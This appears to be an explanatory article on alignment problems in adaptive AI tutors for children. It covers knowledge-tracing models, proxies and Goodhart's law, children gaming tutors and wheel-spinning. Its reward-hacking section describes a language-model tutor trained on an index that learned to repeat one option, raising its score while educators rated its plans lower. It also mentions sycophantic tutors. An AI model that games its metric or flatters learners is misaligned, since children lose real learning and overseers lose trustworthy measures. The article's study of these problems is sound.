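# Alignment problems in adaptive AI tutors for children

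## What an adaptive tutor does and what it might be aiming at

An adaptive tutor is software that changes what it teaches based on an estimate of what each student knows. Schools have used such programs since the 1980s, mostly for mathematics, and the newest ones hold a conversation with the child.

For example, a ten-year-old girl is working on fractions with an older kind of tutor. The screen shows 1/2 + 1/3. She adds the tops and the bottoms and types 2/5. The software compares this with the right answer, 5/6, and with a stored list of common mistakes. It finds a match, so it lowers its estimate of the probability that she can add fractions with different denominators, say from 0.6 to 0.3. Then it shows a hint about cutting both fractions into pieces of the same size. She rewrites the sum as 3/6 + 2/6 and gets 5/6. Because its estimate is still low, the software gives her another exercise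 of the same type, 1/4 + 1/6. She answers 5/12 without help, so the software raises its estimate to about 0.7 and picks the next exercise.

The subject model stores correct solutions and known mistakes. The learner model is a running estimate of what the child knows, and the policy is the rule that turns that estimate into a next action. The interface is what she reads and types into.

VanLehn (2006), in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, argued that tutors built very differently behave in much the same way, running two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and selects the next task. The inner loop runs once per step of a task, gives feedback and hints, and can update the learner model that the outer loop uses. The inner loop gave the hint about equal pieces, and the outer loop chose 1/4 + 1/6.

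Inner loops differ a good deal in when they give feedback and hints. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, marks each step immediately, gives hints on request, and gives one unasked after two wrong steps in a row. Andes, a physics tutor, gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits a whole answer.

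The software already reflects somebody's goals before anyone optimises it. If the girl had written 10/12, whether that counted as a mistake would depend on whether the designers cared about simplifying. VanLehn accordingly defines "incorrect" relative to what the tutor is meant to teach. His best example is Sherlock, a tutor for troubleshooting aircraft electronics. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repairs were correct because they valued time and spare parts differently, so Sherlock displayed messages explaining that an action saved time but raised the cost. VanLehn concluded that the technology is "quite neutral" and that instructors and developers decide what role it plays. That seems right for a tutor whose rules a person wrote, but less obviously so for one that engineers train to increase a metric, because nobody wrote the rules it learns.

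### From the Cognitive Tutor to the chatbot

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, says that a few researchers began using the human tutor as their model for computer-based teaching in the early 1970s. In 1984, Benjamin Bloom gave them further motivation by estimating that personal tutoring raises average achievement by as much as two standard deviations.

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of scores among students. Trials report effects in SDs so that readers can compare tests with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of two SDs moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 98th percentile, and a gain of a quarter of an SD moves the same student to about the 60th. Vendors often convert SDs into years of schooling, but the conversion depends on how much students normally gain in a year. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls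 out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, reports a gain of 0.258 SD in a trial in Sierra Leone, which Google DeepMind equated with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical gain of only 0.15 to 0.22 SD per year. Where students normally gain more than that, 0.258 SD would equal less schooling.

The Algebra Cognitive Tutor grew out of research programs at Carnegie Mellon University that taught geometry proofs and programming. According to VanLehn, it was the most widely used system of its kind in 2006, and classes typically used it two days a week and spent the other three on group work and projects. Observers of its geometry predecessor saw students compare progress with their neighbours and raise their hands when neither the software nor the neighbour could help. The teachers liked this because it left them free for the harder questions.

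Conversational tutors existed before today's language models. AutoTutor, another of VanLehn's cases, asked open questions about physics and used statistical methods to pick out ideas in the typed replies. The newer tutors are chatbots built on large language models, and they can talk about nearly any school subject. Google's version, Guided Learning, answers a question with smaller questions. Google added it to its Gemini chatbot in August 2025. In November 2026, it began putting Guided Learning into Google Classroom, its platform for schoolwork, in every country, for schools that had already enabled Gemini.

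The four parts are harder to identify in a tutor built on a language model. The subject model is spread through the trained weights, and the learner model may be only the conversation so far. There is often hardly any outer loop, because the child decides what to ask about next.

### Learning, and the numbers that stand in for it

A tutor "aims at" its reward, which is the number that its makers designed or trained its policy to increase. The phrase is defined this way because software has no intentions that anyone could question it about.

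What people want from the girl's half hour is something else. They want her to be able to add fractions next month, on paper, in a problem that looks unlike the ones she practised. Learning in this sense is lasting, unaided and transferable. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define it as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer, and set it against performance, the temporary ups and downs that one can measure during practice or just after. ("Unaided" needs adding for tutors, since the tutor is itself an aid.)

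Performance during practice and lasting learning can diverge in either direction. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which people studied lists of words until they could recall every one. One group then stopped, while the other went on for as many rounds again. The second group's scores were already at the maximum, but they remembered more up to four weeks later. A tutor that recorded only accuracy would have detected no change during the extra rounds. The opposite case, in which performance improves more than learning does, is more worrying. Practising one thing over and over usually improves results on the day, but spreading practice out usually does more for retention. When the British postal service wanted its staff to learn to type postcodes, the workers who spread their practice over more days learned the keystrokes better. A tutor rewarded for correct answers on the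 day would therefore tend to set long runs of near-identical sums. Most of this evidence concerns word lists and physical skills, so it is unclear how large the gap is for fractions practised on a screen.

A tutor cannot measure today what a student will be able to do next month. In VanLehn's terms, a learning event happens in the student's mind, and the computer registers only steps on the interface. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the learning they want, such as correct answers, minutes of use, marks for mastering a skill or test scores.

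A proxy can work well until someone optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point in 1975 about monetary measures, which became unreliable after central banks adopted them as targets. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) adds that training a model consists of optimizing a measure, so the law necessarily applies to machine learning.

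Researchers call the resulting failure reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the purpose it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, across all possible (randomised) policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it is the same whatever the policy does. By that standard, every useful proxy for learning is hackable. The result is strong but does little to distinguish between proxies, because "all possible policies" includes absurd tutors that nobody would build.

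*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which starts from an existing policy. Write J(π, R) for the true reward R that a policy π collects on average. A policy that engineers have optimised for the proxy is hacking if

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where π_base is the policy they started from. For a tutor, R might be the score on an unaided test a month later. If training raises the count of correct answers and the later score drops below where it was before training, the tutor is reward hacking. A tutor that raised the count and left the later score unchanged would pass this test, though it too would have gained reward without serving the purpose.

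Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, came close to demonstrating that training a tutor to score higher on an index can make educators rate its plans lower. They had a commercial language model plan five activities for a student described in a short text. For each activity, the model chose from set options, such as how much support to give. The index, which ran from −1 to +1, averaged scores for how well each choice fit the description. They then trained an open model, as a stand-in for the commercial one, on the choices that scored highest. On the 30 cases that had scored worst, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42. Trained educators, who did not know which plans had changed, rated the original plans 4.46 out of 5 and the new ones 3.03.

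The best-scoring plan repeated the single best option five times because nothing in the index connected one activity with the next, and the trained model produced such a plan in every case. It also prescribed the same kind of task, repeated practice, to each of 200 students who were not in its training data. The score for adapting to the student had gone up even though the model no longer adapted the kind of task to the student.

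No children took part in this study, and its result has other possible explanations. The new plans also had shorter, more generic descriptions, which may account for some of the fall, and no educator rated the stand-in model before its training. Even at the start, the index had no visible relation to the educators' ratings, so it may always have been a poor measure rather than a good one that optimisation made worse. But nine in ten of the first ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little room for any relation to show.

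### Whose aims

The girl may just want to finish. Developers train chatbots largely on users' preferences, and *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), a study of AI-written programming hints, warns that in education these preferences often favour ease over teaching value. Learning often needs what *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) calls "corrective friction". Something has to show her that 2/5 is wrong, and why, even if she would prefer agreement.

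A child's parents may want better marks or less screen time. Her teacher wants to know who is stuck and on what. The school has to justify the expense. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), a template for mapping what each group looks for in classroom AI, rates cost-effectiveness and student performance as high priorities for administrators. The vendor needs schools to adopt and keep the product. Governments also have a stake. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports on the firms the UK government picked to develop tutoring tools for schools.

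Some of these aims conflicted in the autumn of 2026. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in September New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing AI tools in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles restricted AI for students of all ages. According to Rojas, Google said that a district blocking its AI tools would also lose its search engine, because the two are "deeply integrated". Los Angeles still disabled the AI-written summaries in Google searches on school devices in November, probably with another company's software, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access*. A leader of the parents' group that had pressed for this called Google's conduct "corporate overreach into public schools". Google has promised that school pupils' access to its AI products will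 stay off until an administrator turns it on, a change it expects to make in early 2027.

The dispute bears directly on tutors, even though a search summary is not one. Google's *AI and learning* describes Guided Learning as helping people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away". *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, from the children's media non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that the AI features in ordinary Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments in the non-profit's test. Google planned to pilot Guided Learning inside Search in some American schools that same November. The same company therefore offers both a tool meant to guide children to an answer and one that can do their homework for them, and a child who wants to finish quickly can choose either.

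### What is different about children

Children seldom choose the product. In August 2026 Google opened Gemini in Classroom, previously limited to students 18 and over, to school pupils of every age. The change applied only to districts that had already let students use Gemini, and Google had announced it in June. Even so, Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, found an Ohio principal who had learned of it from a news story. Parents can be even further from the decision. Keierleber describes a Brooklyn mother who learned from her fourth grader that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing books in his classroom. A ten-year-old who dislikes an assigned tutor mostly cannot delete it, as an adult could delete a language app, and an adult has to give legal consent on her behalf to what it records about her.

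The child is also badly placed to notice that the tutor is failing. Soderstrom and Bjork review evidence that people mistake their performance during practice for learning, and sometimes prefer the less effective method because it feels better. This evidence concerns learners in general and does not show that children are worse judges than adults. But children are probably not much better, and they have less say when they do notice a problem.

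Finally, the tutor changes the child it measures. Some of that change is the purpose of teaching, but the child also adapts to being measured. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) draws on the sociology of measurement to argue that an indicator becomes part of the system it was supposed to describe once people act on it. Adults adapt to software too, but a ten-year-old is still working out what doing mathematics involves. If she discovers that a third press of the hint button shows the answer, her next correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding than her first, but a learner model that counts only correct answers will still raise its estimate of her skill.

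## How a tutor estimates what a child knows

A child's answers are uncertain evidence of whether she knows a skill, because she may guess correctly without knowing it or slip despite knowing it. Knowledge tracing updates the estimate of her knowledge after each answer, allowing for guesses and slips. The methods range from a short formula to a language model with billions of weights, and they can give very different estimates for the same child.

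### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, set out what became the standard method, and according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) tutoring systems still run it today. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill separately. A child either knows the skill or does not, and practice can move her from not knowing to knowing. The standard version leaves out forgetting because, as Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, explain, researchers typically apply it to practice over short periods. Four numbers describe a skill:

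- Prior: the probability that a child knows it before the first exercise.
- Learning (T): the probability that a child who does not know it picks it up from one exercise.
- Slip (S): the probability that a child who knows it answers wrongly.
- Guess (G): the probability that a child who does not know it answers correctly.

Write p for the current estimate that she knows the skill. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

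P(knows | right) = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G].

The top is the chance that she knew the skill and did not slip. The bottom adds the only other route to a right answer, which is not knowing and guessing. After a wrong answer, the same rule gives

P(knows | wrong) = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)].

Finally, the tutor raises its estimate because the child may have learned something from the exercise itself. If P is the estimate so far, the new estimate is P + (1 − P)T. The tutor takes this step after wrong answers too, since a child can learn from a mistake.

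Suppose that for adding fractions the prior is 0.3, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2, and that a girl gets her first sum right. The chance that she knew the skill and did not slip is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that she did not know it and guessed is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that she knew it is 0.27/0.41, or 0.66. The learning step then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. The usual mastery threshold is 0.95, so the tutor passes her after three sums. If she had got the second sum wrong, the estimate would have dropped back to 0.30.

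The guess rate strongly affects how fast the estimate rises. Each right answer multiplies the odds that she knows the skill by (1 − S)/G, which here is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the exercise offers only two options, a child who knows nothing is right half the time. The multiplier should then be 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the same three answers justify much lower estimates.

| Right answers in a row | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if the guess rate is 0.5 |
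|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

At 0.81 she should still be practising. With the correct guess rate, she would need six right answers in a row to pass 0.95. No one could detect the error from her three answers, because a child who knew the skill would have given the same three.

Designers usually fit the four numbers to the records of many earlier students. According to *StanBKT* (2026), the common procedure is expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating when each student probably learned the skill and choosing the values that make the recorded answers most likely. The standard version uses the same values for every child, so it overestimates the knowledge of a child who guesses more than average or exploits the hints to get answers.

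The values also set the pace. Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, ran a logic tutor for university students with a prior of 0.01, learning of 0.01, slip of 0.1 and guess of 0.3. On those settings a student would need seven correct uses of a rule in a row to pass 0.95. (Their tutor did not use that threshold. It compared each student with the average of earlier classes.)

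### Item response theory

If the designers filed 1/2 + 1/4 and 5/6 + 7/8 under one skill, standard Bayesian knowledge tracing treats a right answer to either as the same evidence. Item response theory, the framework behind most modern standardised tests, puts the difficulty of the question into the formula. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, places the child's ability θ and the question's difficulty b on one scale:

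P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When a child's ability equals the question's difficulty, she has an even chance of answering correctly. If her ability is one unit above the difficulty, her chance is 73%, and if it is one unit below, 27%. A fuller version of the model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones. At a discrimination of 2, the same one-unit advantage gives an 88% chance, and at 0.5 only 62%. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a question with low discrimination, often the result of ambiguous wording or irrelevant complexity, provides little diagnostic information however hard it is.

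This lets a tutor compare children who have answered different questions, and a teacher can see why one right answer counted for more than another. But the basic formula doesn't model learning, so it suits a test, during which ability should stay roughly constant, better than a month of lessons. Some learner models therefore use the logistic formula with the child's past answers as an input. Performance factors analysis, for example, uses counts of the child's earlier successes and failures on a skill to predict whether the next answer will be right.

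### Deep knowledge tracing

In 2015 Piech and colleagues replaced the hand-built formulas with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Their model, deep knowledge tracing, processes all of a child's past exercises in order, each with a label and a mark for right or wrong. After each exercise, it outputs the probability, for every skill, that the child will answer the next exercise on that skill correctly. Training adjusts the network's weights so that these predictions fit what students in the records did next. Khajah and colleagues count about 250,000 weights in the network for 50 skills, compared with 200 parameters in Bayesian knowledge tracing.

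Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC, the "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Piech and colleagues reported an AUC 25% higher than the best earlier result on data from ASSISTments, an American platform for school mathematics.

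Khajah and colleagues asked where the gain came from. They listed patterns that only the network could use: recent answers predict better than old ones, the order of exercises matters, some skills resemble each other, and some students do better at everything. They then extended the older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, to include forgetting, automatic grouping of similar exercises, and a term for each student's general ability. The extended version predicted as well as the network, and its parameters were still easy to interpret.

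Without such extensions, Bayesian knowledge tracing performs worse than newer models. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, found AUCs on ASSISTments data of 0.57 for Bayesian knowledge tracing, 0.71 for performance factors analysis and 0.75 for deep knowledge tracing. The gap between the Bayesian and deep models was much smaller on Korean test-preparation data, where their AUCs were 0.57 and 0.63.

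These scores depend a good deal on how researchers prepare the data. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, got 0.83 from deep knowledge tracing on a different release of ASSISTments data from about the same year. *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (2026) lists several reasons why comparisons vary, including leakage. If the data has a separate row for each skill an exercise involves, a model can be given the result in one row and then "predict" it in the next.

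Teachers can't check the network the way they can check Bayesian knowledge tracing. A teacher who doubts a guess rate of 0.2 can look at the exercise and argue for 0.5, but can't do this with any single one of the network's 250,000 weights. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a right answer also always raises the estimate, as long as slip and guess add up to less than 1. Hooshyar and colleagues found that the deep model's estimate for a skill moved the wrong way, down after a right answer or up after a wrong one, in 41% of cases. Some of these moves are probably harmless, since tiny moves count the same as large ones.

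### Language models as estimators

All the methods so far reduce an answer to right or wrong. A language model can read the answer itself, as well as a chat, a program or an essay. This matters for chatbot tutors because the evidence of what a student knows in a conversation is buried in free-form language, as *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) observes.

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, had a language model read a tutoring chat and judge the student GOOD or BAD. They used the difference between the model's scores for the two words as their estimate of the student's ability. They estimated the difficulty of the tutor's next question in the same way, with the words HARD and EASY, and used a version of the Rasch formula to turn ability and difficulty into the probability of a correct reply. They trained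 the model on past chats to improve these predictions. On real chats between tutors and students, it reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for deep knowledge tracing. On chats in which an older language model played the student, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63.

An AUC of 0.65 means that the model ranks a right reply above a wrong one about two times in three, which is a weak basis for deciding what a child should do next. In one chat that Huang and colleagues print, the student gives five replies, four of them wrong, while the estimate of ability climbs from 0.22 to 0.63. They interpret the rise as gradual learning with the tutor's help, but the model could also have picked up a general tendency for students to improve as a chat goes on. A language model also labeled the replies as right or wrong, so there is no separate test of the student's knowledge to show which explanation is right.

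Several teams have given language models ordinary answer histories instead, and without special training the models predict poorly. Worden and colleagues tested four open models on the histories of 500 students, including the full text of each question. The models predicted the next answer correctly 52% to 56% of the time, while always predicting "right" would have scored 51%. They tended to overestimate the students. Llama 3.3 was correct in 85% of cases where the student answered correctly but only 13% of cases where the student answered incorrectly, so a tutor relying on it would miss most of the children who were about to make a mistake.

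Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, using data from an online learning platform. GPT-4o-mini was correct 59% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 66.5%, which only matched a baseline that ignored the individual student. Deep knowledge tracing reached 72% and cost less than $2 a year to run for 100,000 students, compared with more than $1,200 for the cheapest language model.

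Training a language model on student data improves its predictions, but studies disagree about how much. Hooshyar and colleagues raised a small Llama model's AUC from 0.69 to 0.77, still below the 0.83 from deep knowledge tracing. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) trained an even smaller Llama model and got 0.90, compared with 0.73 for deep knowledge tracing. The most likely explanation for the difference is that their model was given the text of the questions, while Hooshyar and colleagues supplied only question numbers and skill names. When Norris and colleagues reduced their input to question numbers, their model's AUC fell to 0.77.

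Yet when Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave question text to a small purpose-built network, it performed barely better than the best model without text. A 17-point lead on a single dataset should be replicated on others before anyone builds a tutor on it. None of these comparisons included the strongest models of 2026, so how well those would do is unknown.

The evidence is thinner for programs and essays. Worden and colleagues describe open-ended knowledge tracing, which uses a language model to encode students' code so that the estimate can reflect what a student wrote as well as whether it ran. For essays, Hooshyar and colleagues cite a study in which language models had trouble with negation and multilingual writing. A model can also explain its estimate in plain words, but *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) warns that such explanations are prone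 to hallucination. The model may give a fluent reason for moving a child on that has little to do with how it reached the estimate. Hooshyar and colleagues would rather have a specialised learner model maintain the estimate and a language model handle the conversation.

### Why the best predictor may not teach best

A tutor needs to estimate what a child knows to decide, for instance, whether the child should do another sum. González-Brenes and Huang (2015), in *Your model is predictive*, examined whether the usual prediction scores identify models that are good for such decisions. From 1.2 million answers by 25,000 middle-school mathematics students, they deliberately selected the skills on which, according to a simple form of performance factors analysis, earlier successes made no difference to later answers. The model is useless for deciding when to stop practice on these skills, because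 it would prescribe endless practice on the hard ones and none on the easy ones. Its AUC was still 0.85, because it had learned which skills were hard, and that is enough to sort right answers from wrong ones when the answers to all skills are pooled.

They also compared dividing the exercises into 90 skills with dividing them into 27. The longer list predicted answers better, with an AUC of 0.74 against 0.69. They then replayed the records to count how many exercises a tutor would have set before the predicted chance of a right answer reached 60%. The longer list required 88 exercises per student and the shorter one 56, and students' answers after the stopping point were slightly worse under the longer list. Choosing the list with the higher AUC would therefore have given students over 50% more exercises with no visible benefit.

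The replay used records from a tutor that did not adapt, so it cannot show what students would have learned under either list. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* points out that a coarse list can produce estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong. If "fractions" is one skill, the tutor can move a child on after she answers a run of easy questions about halves and quarters, even though she cannot do harder fraction sums.

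The same number may also mean different things in different models. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a child knows the skill, while a neural model estimates the probability that her next answer will be right. In the worked example, even a child who knows how to add fractions slips one time in ten, so her chance of a right answer never exceeds 0.9. A tutor that applied the usual threshold of 0.95 to her chance of a right answer would keep her practising indefinitely.

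Meng and colleagues measured the effect by replaying ASSISTments records with a threshold of 0.80. Each case was one student's run of answers on one skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing would have moved the student on in 89% of cases, and deep knowledge tracing, the far better predictor, in 11%. Neither model performed well. Raising the Bayesian threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 changed the students' accuracy on their next few answers by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the estimate did little to separate students who were ready from those who were not.

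A simple estimate may be good enough for some decisions. Tithi and colleagues used one to choose between two kinds of worked example, one with missing justifications to fill in and one with errors to find. Students taught this way averaged 72 out of 100 on the final test, against 66 for students who got random exercises. A third group, whose exercises were chosen by a neural network using a much more detailed description of each student, also averaged 72. The trial covered 113 undergraduates, and the analysis left out anyone who did not finish. Choosing the wrong kind of example is also less harmful to a student than moving on too early.

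### The same answers, different knowledge

Even a model that fits the answers perfectly can be wrong about what children know. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, the expected share of right answers after t exercises is

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − prior)(1 − T)^t.

González-Brenes and Huang give this formula in a footnote. The prior and the guess rate appear only inside the product (1 − S − G)(1 − prior). If slip and learning stay the same, any two pairs of prior and guess rate that give the same product therefore predict the same learning curve.

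In the worked example the product is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If slip and learning stay at 0.1 but the prior falls to 0.02 and the guess rate rises to 0.4, the product is 0.5 × 0.98, which is also 0.49. Under both sets of values, 41% of children get the first sum right, 61% the sixth and 73% the eleventh. But under the original values 30% of the children could add fractions before they started, while under the new ones only 2% could and the rest had a 40% chance of guessing each answer correctly. After the girl gets three answers right, the tutor's estimate of the probability that she can add fractions is 0.98 under the original values, so it passes her, but 0.58 under the new ones.

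Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. Individual histories can determine the prior and the guess rate, although the average curve cannot. Under the original values, 28% of children get both of the first two sums right, compared with only 19% under the new ones, because a child who knows the skill tends to be right repeatedly and a guesser does not. Thousands of complete histories would show this difference, but histories from a few dozen children on a rarely used skill might not. The fitting procedure may then return different values depending on its starting values.

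A fitted model can also give a high probability of mastery to children who still make many mistakes. González-Brenes and Huang plot a skill with slip and guess rates of 0.3 each. After 15 exercises the estimated probability of mastery is close to 1, although a slip rate of 0.3 means that even children who have mastered the skill get three answers in ten wrong. González-Brenes and Huang suggest that such a result can come from a faulty list of skills or from confusing teaching material. A tutor that used only the mastery estimate would pass these children.

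Adding forgetting to the model adds a parameter that the child's answers may not determine. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* reports that its model's parameters were recovered exactly when the practice followed a suitable design, but that recovery broke down on ordinary observational data. Designers can plan for the tutor to collect more informative answers. Having the child type an answer instead of choosing between two options brings the guess rate close to zero for most fraction sums. Setting the same kind of sum a week later, without hints, gives the model some evidence about forgetting.

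## How the estimate of a child's knowledge goes wrong

A learner model with sensible parameter values can still misjudge a child, because it relies on assumptions that are each false for some children. It assumes that the child is trying to solve the exercise and that she will learn the skill with enough practice. It usually also assumes that she is typical of the students whose records were used to set the values.

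### Gaming the system

A child games the system when she uses hints or feedback to get correct answers without thinking about the material. She may press the hint button until the last hint gives the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the software accepts a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied how gaming the system relates to learning in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004).

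The researchers studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 in five American classrooms during a two-lesson tutor unit on drawing scatterplots. Two of them watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed beforehand, using peripheral vision so that nobody would know who was being watched. In 563 observations, they recorded students gaming the tutor 3% of the time and chatting off-topic 11% of the time. But 17 of the 70 students, or 24%, gamed the tutor at least once.

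Students who gamed more scored lower on the test after the unit (the correlation was −0.38), and no other off-task behaviour was significantly correlated with the scores. The eight most frequent gamers averaged 44%, while the 53 students who never gamed averaged 78%. Much of this gap existed before the students used the tutor, since the same eight had averaged 8% on the first test and the non-gamers 49%. Baker and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 24 non-gamers who had started just as low, with an average of 7%, and found that they averaged 68% on the later test.

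A gap of 24 points between children who started at the same level is large, but it depends on eight students, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in ten if gaming made no difference. Three percent of the 563 observations is only about 17, so the researchers probably saw most of the "frequent" gamers do it only once or twice. The comparison also doesn't show whether gaming caused the gap. Children may game on the steps they find hardest, in which case gaming is partly a sign of being stuck. Baker and colleagues thought boredom was an unlikely cause of gaming, because the frequent gamers spent about as much time as the non-gamers on other off-task behaviour.

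Gamed answers can push the learner model's estimate too high or too low. The Cognitive Tutor gives credit only for a right answer on the first try, so typing 1, 2, 3, 4 usually counts as a mistake, even if the child could have solved the problem. But Baker and colleagues point out that a tutor eventually runs out of exercises and repeats old ones. Suppose a girl copied 5/12 from the last hint for 1/4 + 1/6, and the same sum comes up again two days later. If she remembers the answer, she will get it right whether or not she can add fractions. With the values used earlier, three remembered answers would take her past the mastery threshold.

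A tutor can also make the opposite error and underestimate a child who can add fractions but asks for hints because she wants to finish. Many tutors count a hint request as a wrong answer. With the same values, one request would cancel the credit from a first right answer, and the tutor would give her more of the exercises she was trying to get through.

Designers first tried to make gaming harder by splitting hints into several levels, removing the final hint that gave the answer, or making students wait between hints. In 2004 Baker and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that these changes worked, and they warned of an arms race in which students find new loopholes. Such changes also hinder children who use hints well. Limiting the changes to students with low starting scores would not have solved this, because in the classrooms Baker's team studied, it would have affected 24 students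 who never gamed as well as the eight who gamed most.

One proposal is software that detects gaming as it happens and responds only to the child who is doing it. Because gaming is rare, false alarms are a serious problem for any such detector. Suppose children game 3% of the time, and a detector catches 80% of gaming but wrongly flags 5% of honest work. Out of 1,000 short stretches of work, it would flag 24 of the 30 gamed ones and about 48 of the 970 honest ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

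Scooter the Tutor, an on-screen character that reacts to gaming, was one attempt at a targeted response. In *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, Rodrigo and Beck (2014) studied 116 students in the Philippines who used a scatterplot tutor and found that Scooter made no difference to how often they got stuck on a skill without mastering it. Their causal analysis also suggested that being stuck leads to gaming. The analysis relied partly on observation, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied how stuck students were. If the analysis is right, a response that only discourages gaming does not address its cause.

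Baker and colleagues also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could see and use in grading. They conceded that it might reward students for appearing to try, which would make it another proxy that students could game.

### Practice that never ends

The researchers Joseph Beck and Yue Gong use the term "wheel-spinning" for when a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it in a reasonable time. It results from a tutor that lets students stop practising a skill only when they reach the mastery threshold.

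Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes that every exercise gives a child who lacks the skill the same chance of learning it. If that chance is 0.1, about 35% of the children who start without the skill will still lack it after ten exercises, and only 4% after thirty. The model therefore implies that every child eventually learns the skill. But a child who has never understood what a denominator is may have almost no chance of learning to add fractions from another exercise. With the values used earlier, if she gets every answer wrong, the model's estimate that she knows the skill settles at about 0.11. If she guesses correctly one time in five, she will need roughly 150 exercises on average before three correct guesses in a row push the estimate past the threshold.

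How common wheel-spinning is depends heavily on how it is defined. *Early Detection of Wheel Spinning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares two tests on records from algebra and geometry tutors. Beck and Gong's test counts a student as wheel-spinning on a skill if she does not get three right answers in a row within her first ten tries. The other test uses Bayesian knowledge tracing to predict the chance that her next answer will be right. The test classifies her once another answer, right or wrong, would hardly change that prediction. If the predicted chance is then close to its maximum, she counts as having mastered the skill, and otherwise as wheel-spinning.

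| Records | Pairs of student and skill | Wheel-spinning by the three-in-a-row test | Wheel-spinning by the prediction test | Flagged pairs on which both tests agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, first section | 132,551 | 6.6% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Algebra, second section | 419,832 | 0.56% | 2.17% | 14.1% |
| Geometry | 8,175 | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.6% |

The tests differ in which students they count as stuck, as well as how many. A child who begins with a string of mistakes and then improves can pass the first test but fail the second, because the early mistakes weigh heavily on the prediction. The reverse can happen to a child who first gets three correct answers in a row only after the tenth try.

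Both tests also leave out students who stopped before there was enough evidence to judge, some of whom may have given up because they were stuck. EdSurge's *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019) warns that students who keep trying without improving may become less likely to persist.

A tutor can often detect wheel-spinning before the tenth exercise. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that used only the percentage of steps a student had got right. After four steps, 93.5% of the students it flagged were wheel-spinning by the prediction test, and it found 77.1% of all such cases. The model did well partly because the prediction test is itself calculated from right and wrong answers. By the three-in-a-row test, their best model did less well after four steps, with 77% of its flags correct and 64% of the cases found. All the models missed most cases in the second algebra section, where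 wheel-spinning was rarest.

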